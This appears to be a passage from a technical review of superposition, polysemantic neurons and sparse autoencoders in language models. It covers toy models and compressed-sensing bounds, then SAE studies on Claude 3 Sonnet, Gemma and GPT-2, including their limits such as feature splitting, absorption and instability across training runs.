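A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more if small overlaps are acceptable. For two random directions of length 1, the chance that their dot product is larger than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions contains fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps this much is less than $N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that number is no more than 1, at least one set of $N$ directions must have no such pair. So at least

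$$N = e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions fit. With overlaps of up to 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

But a network must read features correctly when several are present, and their small overlaps add up. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ other features are present at full strength, and each is as likely to interfere positively as negatively, the total interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features cause an error of about 0.1, while 1,000 cause an error about as large as the signal.

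When too many features are active at once, different inputs can become identical inside the network. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red) lands on the same point as a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). No method of reading the point could tell them apart. But if at most two of the three primaries are present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

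### Recovering sparse features

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when a list of $n$ numbers can be recovered from fewer than $n$ measurements. If at most $k$ of the numbers are nonzero, about $k \log(n/k)$ suitable measurements are enough, though recovery is impossible in general. For 100 active features out of a million, this is about 900 measurements, up to a constant factor. The hidden dimensions in the toy model correspond to the measurements, so a layer could in principle hold enough information to recover far more features than it has dimensions.

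However, the usual recovery methods in compressed sensing search for a sparse list that fits the measurements, while the toy network has to recover every feature in one step, with a weighted sum and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map has to recover all the features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as the square of $k$, instead of roughly in proportion to $k$.

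Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many active features the toy model's one-step reading can identify when each feature is either on or off. With $n$ features in $m$ dimensions and well-spread directions, it can identify the active features in almost every random input with up to about $m/\log n$ of them. For the reading to work on every possible combination, the number of active features must stay below about $\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these formulas give roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. The proofs also use negative biases, like those that trained toy models learn, to remove the interference on inactive features.

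The proofs show that good weights exist, but training might not find them. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions but left out the rest, even though all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. The researchers' approximation, which matched the trained networks well, shows that this width grows roughly as $k \log(n/k)$, the same formula as in compressed sensing, with $k$ now the average number of active features.

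Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds on how much superposition can lower the loss in a variant that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. For the cube and extremely sparse features, the largest possible reduction in loss grows as $m^3$ with superposition but only as $m$ without it. However, their proof relies on an intricate set of directions, and they doubt that ordinary training would find anything so structured.

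### Storing features and computing with them

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, $|x_i|$, with inputs that could now be negative. A network can do this for one feature with two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Doing the same for 100 features would take 200 neurons, but these networks had only 40. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were dense, but to several when they were sparse enough, which let the network approximate the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

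Researchers worked out how some of these shared neurons function. In a simplified example, a neuron receives the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −½. It sends its output to the first answer with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2. If only the second feature is present, with value −1, the neuron's activation is ½. That adds 1 to the second answer, which is correct, and only ¼ to the first. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the activation is 2. The first answer gets 1, which is correct, but the second gets 4 when it should get 0. Another neuron corrects this by strongly lowering the second answer whenever the first feature is positive. The total falls below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

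Computing in superposition takes much more space than storing. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that detect whether particular pairs of features are both present. If only a few features are active at a time, the dimensions needed to store the answers grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. But the neurons needed to compute any chosen list of answers grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, if the network has a fixed depth and stores each weight with fixed precision. Doubling the number of answers therefore adds a roughly fixed number of dimensions for storage but requires at least about 1.4 times as many neurons for computation. This limit applies to a design that must handle every such list, so a network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons.

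It is also harder to show that a trained network computes in superposition. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply a ReLU to 100 features with 50 neurons. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixture.

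Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. With squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. So whether superposition appears can depend on the loss function, and squared error didn't produce it for this computation, though it readily does for storage.

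### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer with room to spare.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, most simply when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes gives one feature per axis. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single method of reading still recover each feature accurately enough.

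Accidents of training can also put several features on one neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises an account by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights give several features a head start on the same neuron, and training then reinforces the overlap. Regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations, and noise in the neurons can both contribute. Sparse features rarely appear together, so training does little to separate them, even when other neurons are free.

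A neuron may also have a single role that an observer doesn't recognise. For example, a network could multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$, and one of its neurons might track $x+y$. Someone who tested that neuron with one input at a time would see it respond to two unrelated quantities, even though their sum is a sensible part of the calculation.

Observers can also see a meaning where there may be none. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who looked at the inputs that most strongly activated random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for actual neurons. A convincing list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role. Nor does a confusing list show that the network ran out of dimensions for its features.

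How researchers should deal with polysemantic units depends on the cause. They can undo a rotation by choosing better axes, and can perhaps prevent an accident by training differently. Superposition is harder to deal with, because $m$ axes can't give more than $m$ features an axis each. Researchers would have to find a larger set of overlapping directions, as sparse autoencoders try to do, or train models whose features don't overlap, which would probably perform somewhat worse.

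### From the toy model to real networks

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and it explains when superposition is useful. But Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best argument that the results generalise is that the toy model reproduces patterns people have seen in real models. For example, some neurons in the absolute-value networks have one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Like many neurons in language models, these would seem to have a clear meaning to anyone who studied only their strongest activations.

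This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, since other explanations of polysemantic neurons could predict the same pattern. For instance, under Cammarata's recursive generalisation, a neuron might respond most strongly to its original trigger and more weakly to those it acquired later.

More seriously, the experiments assume much of what is in dispute about real models. Their data consists of separate, sparse features by construction, and in most of the experiments the features are also independent. The main model has to reproduce its entire input, so leaving out any feature increases its loss. A real network can discard whatever doesn't help with its task, and nobody knows how many features it keeps or whether each one corresponds to a direction.

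Some evidence comes from real language models. A typical vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so if each token counts as a feature, some of their directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the loss should then fall in inverse proportion to the model's width. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu's group compared open language models and found that the loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1.

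That supports the idea that tokens are in superposition where the model turns its residual stream into predictions. But the study didn't measure the intermediate layers, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. The study also leaves open whether features are in superposition across MLP neurons. Researchers need to know this before they give up on interpreting those neurons directly.

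## Sparse autoencoders on language models

Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy models because they had put them there, but researchers who study a language model must work out which directions represent features from its activations alone. Their most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations using only a few units at a time from a large set. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, will match one feature, but training does not ensure this, so a latent is only a candidate feature.

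Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predate their use on language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, traces the method to work in 2011 and 2014 that trained SAEs directly on images and found latents for simple things such as edges.

### From activations to latents and back

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector $x$ at one place in the network for each token.
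2. Encode each vector into latent activations, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$. There are usually many more latents than numbers in $x$.
3. Decode the latents into an approximation of the original vector, $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one latent.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights and biases to reduce the loss

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

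The language model's weights stay fixed while the SAE is trained. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on latent activity, which leads the SAE to use few latents at a time. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the SAE could reach a perfect but uninformative reconstruction by giving each neuron one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values.

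As an example, take a layer with three neurons whose activations are $x = (3, 4, 2)$, and an SAE with five latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the biases to zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. The encoder then projects $x$ onto each direction and replaces negative results with zero:

| Latent | Direction | Projection of $x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
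| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −3.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 |

The decoder adds five times the first direction to twice the second, which gives $(3, 4, 2)$ again. All three neurons are active, but two latents are enough to describe the vector.

The penalty in this case is $7\lambda$. An SAE whose latents copied the three neurons would also rebuild the vector perfectly, but its penalty would be $9\lambda$. Training therefore favours directions that let a few latents rebuild the vector. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the output by doubling the length of the directions and halving the activations.

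### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty switches off latents that aren't needed, but it also reduces the activations of those that are. If latent 1 in the example has activation $a$ instead of 5, it adds $(5-a)^2$ to the error and $\lambda a$ to the penalty. The total is lowest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the best activation is 4.9, and the SAE slightly underestimates how much of that direction is present.

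TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep the $K$ largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. They therefore don't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the remaining activations. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a difficult argument.

JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues in the same year, give each latent its own threshold $\theta$, which the SAE learns:

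$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias can also set weak readings to zero, but it reduces strong ones too. A bias of −1 turns a reading of 0.3 into 0 and a reading of 5 into 4, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 turns the 0.3 into 0 and keeps the 5 unchanged. The loss then penalises the number of active latents, known as L0, instead of their total strength. Because L0 changes in jumps, training must use approximate gradients to adjust the thresholds.

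McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that both versions make it easier to separate deciding which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. They consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Two teams published evidence in autumn 2023 that SAEs work on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found latents that were easier to interpret than the units that comparable methods produce. Their method needed only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the models had. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described Cunningham and Ewart's study as parallel work with very similar themes. They particularly credited earlier reports by Sharkey and colleagues,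 who had concentrated on SAEs while Bricken's team at Anthropic was still considering them as one of several options.

Another option had been to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training will tend to produce it.

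The team therefore left the model unchanged and split its activations into features after training. They chose SAEs over more powerful methods from compressed sensing, partly because SAEs can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features from the activations.

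"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. With only one layer, the MLP's output goes almost straight into the prediction of the next token, so it is possible to calculate which tokens each latent makes more likely. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096, excluding 168 latents that were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 that were almost never active.

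### The latent for Arabic script

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few latents in detail, which the team acknowledged choosing because they were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from its characters.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The latent was inactive on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". Another latent was active in exactly those places.

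An SAE learns only from activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. To test whether the model used a latent for Arabic script, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution and ran the rest of the model, which then predicted Arabic characters less accurately. They also gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the latent at its highest observed value, and the model continued with Arabic script.

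No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, as the latent did. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated it most, and it appeared in just one of them. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mix of non-English languages. Anyone who studied this model one neuron at a time would probably have missed that it handles Arabic separately.

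The team then trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and a new SAE on its activations. The new SAE also had a latent for Arabic script, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Much of what the latents pick out therefore doesn't depend on the particular training run.

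### How people and models scored the latents

To compare typical latents with typical neurons, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample without knowing which were which. He saw examples from eleven evenly spaced ranges of activation, not just the strongest. He formed a hypothesis about the unit and then gave points for:

- his confidence in it (up to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (up to 5)
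- how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely (up to 3)
- how specific it was (up to 3)

The maximum score was 14, and the team considered units that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 units.

For a larger sample, the team had the language model Claude write an explanation of each unit from examples, then use that explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

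Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents. About 4% of his latents were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

These results are good evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons in this kind of model. They can't show that the same holds in larger models, because a model with only 512 neurons has unusually few to dedicate to individual features. The tests also favour units with narrow triggers, since a short description rarely covers everything about a neuron with a broad but coherent role.

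Latents can also be easy to describe without accounting for everything the layer does. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the MLP's contribution did, so the 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The team warned against reading much into these percentages, because the last few per cent could require a very large number of rare latents.

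Two latents in the smallest dictionary revealed something about how the model writes. One was active on words in capital letters and made an underscore more likely, while the other was active on underscores and made a capitalised word more likely. Together they could produce names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. They aren't connected inside the layer and affect each other only through the text the model generates.

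### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people used. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. This time they decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is also narrower than an MLP layer, so training the SAE takes less compute.

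"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports results for dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents, meaning those never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million in use.

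The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

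Another latent tracked errors in computer code. It responded to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. When the researchers forced it on while the model read correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set its activation far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

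These demonstrations show that the directions can be used to control the model as their descriptions predict. They are weaker evidence of what the latents ordinarily do, because the researchers set the activations to values that never occur in normal use. Removing a latent that is naturally active on a prompt is a better test. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to say how he feels. A latent for wanting to be alone and one for sadness were the two active latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy".

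"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. Claude 3 Opus was also significantly better at explaining 100 random latents than 100 random neurons. This comparison is more relevant than the one-layer result to whether neurons are readable in large models, though it still depends on short automatic explanations.

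### Missing boroughs

The Sonnet dictionaries fell far short of the complete list of features that a safety guarantee would need. Claude could name every London borough and many of their streets, but even in the largest dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends strongly on how often it appears in text. The pattern was similar for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of latents in use, or around once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

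A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. For instance, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This makes the list of latents much harder to use as a safety check, because someone looking for a dangerous concept might have to find the right combination of harmless-looking latents. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to tell whether their latents faithfully captured the model's computations. They also cautioned that a latent for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone.

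### Gemma Scope 2

Few researchers can afford to train SAEs on this scale, and Claude's weights are private. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, whose weights anyone can download. The company hoped researchers would use the tools to study problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

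Gemma Scope 2 covers all five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs on the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the MLP. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to a million, with the widest available only for the residual stream at selected layers. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

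The SAEs use JumpReLU with a penalty that steers them towards a chosen number of active latents, between 10 and 150 per token. A second penalty discourages latents from being active too often. A strong version of it let McDougall and colleagues eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. Automated scoring suggested that common latents were slightly harder to interpret than rare ones. But the team noted that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE. Bricken's team had made the same complaint about two years earlier. When Google DeepMind released the new SAEs, the team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

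Other researchers have begun to use the set. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter model on four narrow tasks and compared their activations with the original's. After training on a logical reasoning task, the activation vectors in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original's, where 1 means an identical direction, but the similarity between the latent activations was only 0.56.

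Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes specific concepts and that the raw comparison hides these changes. This may be right, but thresholds can turn a small change in the activations into a large change in which latents are active. The SAE was also trained only on the original model. Adding random changes of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds alone.

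### How well latents separate concepts

Most comparisons of latents and neurons rely on someone judging a description of the unit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how differently a unit behaves on texts with different labels, such as news stories about sport and business.

Suppose there are $k$ labels. Let $p_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on texts with label $i$, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. The unit's separability is

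$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit behaves identically for every label, $M$ is the same as each $p_i$ and the score is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, the score is 1. A unit can therefore be active for several labels and still score well, provided its strength reveals which label it is.

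The researchers averaged the scores over all units in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and over the latents of two SAEs:

| Labels | Model's own units | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

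Latents separated the labels better than the model's own units did in every set, and the larger dictionary did better than the smaller one. But the separation was far from perfect. For parts of speech, about 18% of the most active latents in the smaller dictionary were the same for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, compared with about 38% of the model's most active units.

This comparison is less informative about neurons than it looks. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean single coordinates of the hidden state after the residual addition, not hidden units of an MLP layer. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to have separate meanings. A unit also scores a perfect 1 if it is active for only one label, which favors latents because they are inactive most of the time. A comparison with MLP neurons would be a much harder test for the SAEs.

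The team also tested whether better separation helps remove a concept from the model. Their method weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. For example, if an activation of 5 has an 80% chance of coming from a sports story, the method reduces it to 1. They measured success as the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus its average drop on the others. On Gemma, applying the method to latents gave better results than applying it to the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead set the relevant latents or units to zero, latents gave better results in only 19 of 40.

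The results were more mixed on a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Using latents again made removal more selective in most cases, but it damaged the model's general ability to predict text much more. The method raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, by 0.03 to 0.27 with the model's own units, depending on the labels, and by 1.3 to 7.1 with latents.

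## Whether the latents are the model's own features

An SAE's training loss doesn't measure how the model later uses the activations, so a dictionary can have a low loss and still split them into different features from the ones the model uses. Researchers have looked for signs of this by changing the dictionary's size, retraining it from different random weights, and applying SAEs to untrained networks.

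### Splitting

If SAEs found a model's own features, enlarging the dictionary should eventually produce a final list of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the entries on such a list canonical units. The list would have to be unique and complete, and its entries atomic, meaning that they don't divide into smaller ones. Bricken's team had already given a reason to doubt that latents are atomic. In their one-layer model, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

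Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions had added missing information, while one that worsened them duplicated something the SAE already represented. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the smallest had nothing similar. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the 768, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

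A different problem with larger dictionaries is that some of their latents represent combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. If "blue" and "square" both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents but only √2, about 1.41, with a single latent for "blue square". The L1 penalty therefore favours the combined latent even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

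The team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE to look for such combinations. The second SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

This shows that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the model lacks a separate Einstein feature. A network might place that feature close to "scientist" because the two are related. The second SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Some researchers hope to avoid splitting by decomposing the model's weights instead.

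### Absorption

Some splitting does little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants to detect both kinds of words can use the two latents together.

They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call absorption. A latent seems to track a general property but goes silent on particular examples, and a more specific latent takes over its work. Imagine that a model represents "starts with L" and "the word lion" as two directions of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at right angles. Every "lion" starts with L, so its activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$, while any other L word gives $f_1$. An SAE can rebuild both perfectly in two ways:

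| | L latent on other L words | L latent on "lion" | Lion latent on "lion" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With full absorption, the lion latent's direction becomes $f_1 + f_2$, so it also supplies the L part. The L latent's encoder direction is $f_1 - f_2$, so its activation is 1 on other L words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "lion".

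Chanin and colleagues proved that partial absorption helps too. If the lion latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the L direction, the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability of "lion" and $p_{10}$ that of any other L word. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, as long as "lion" sometimes occurs. The proof lets the lion latent's direction grow longer than 1. If the SAE has to keep it at length 1, the latent's activation rises to √2, so full absorption lowers the penalty on "lion" from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. It still wins.

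Experiments on synthetic data gave the same result. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed one of them when another occurred only alongside it.

Researchers studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. Ablating this second latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Ablation had little effect if the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that matched a linear probe for "starts with S". The second latent had therefore been supplying the first letter as well as the word.

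Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from the first Gemma Scope release, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. These counts are probably too low, because they leave out cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the general latent stays weakly active. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for deception could look reliable on every example a researcher reads and still fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

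### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

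Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear descriptions, so a single training run misses latents that people could interpret.

How much SAEs agree with one another depends on the method. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger SAEs were converging on a true list of the model's features.

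Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The model and dictionary are smaller than the Llama ones, and the test compared only decoder directions.

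Removing stable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns in the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

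The unstable latents may still matter. Average damage over ordinary text is a poor measure of a rare feature's importance, and the features that worry safety researchers may be very rare.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though their directions differed. Two SAEs can use different pairs of directions in a plane and still reconstruct the same points. So a latent that does not reappear in another run need not be noise, but it gives no reason to think that the model uses that particular direction.

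### The part the dictionary leaves out

No SAE reconstructs activations exactly, and the remaining error could contain features that the SAE missed. The GPT-2 dictionaries from Leask and colleagues show roughly how large this error is. Setting the activations to zero raises the model's loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstructions instead.

| Latents | Squared error | Loss recovered |
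|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

A dictionary 128 times the size of the smallest one still has over 40% of the smallest one's error. The last column looks better, but setting a layer of the residual stream to zero ruins the model, so even a small percentage of that damage can matter. For example, if zeroing the layer raised the loss from 3 to 11, a reconstruction that recovered 98% of the increase would leave the loss at 3.16.

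The errors also do more harm than their size suggests. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B. The SAE explained 86.4% of the variance, but its errors shifted the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee had reported a factor of 2 to 4.5 in 2024. These results suggest that the part the SAE misses is not just noise.

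Claflin suggests that SAEs miss how features combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". He added a component that predicts the SAE's error from its latents, including products of pairs of latents, and cut the error by 23%. But most of the correction came from the linear part of this component, and only 4.5% from the products. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of the linear part. The experiment is therefore better evidence of structure in the error than of a separate way of encoding combinations.

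### Random networks and a dead salmon

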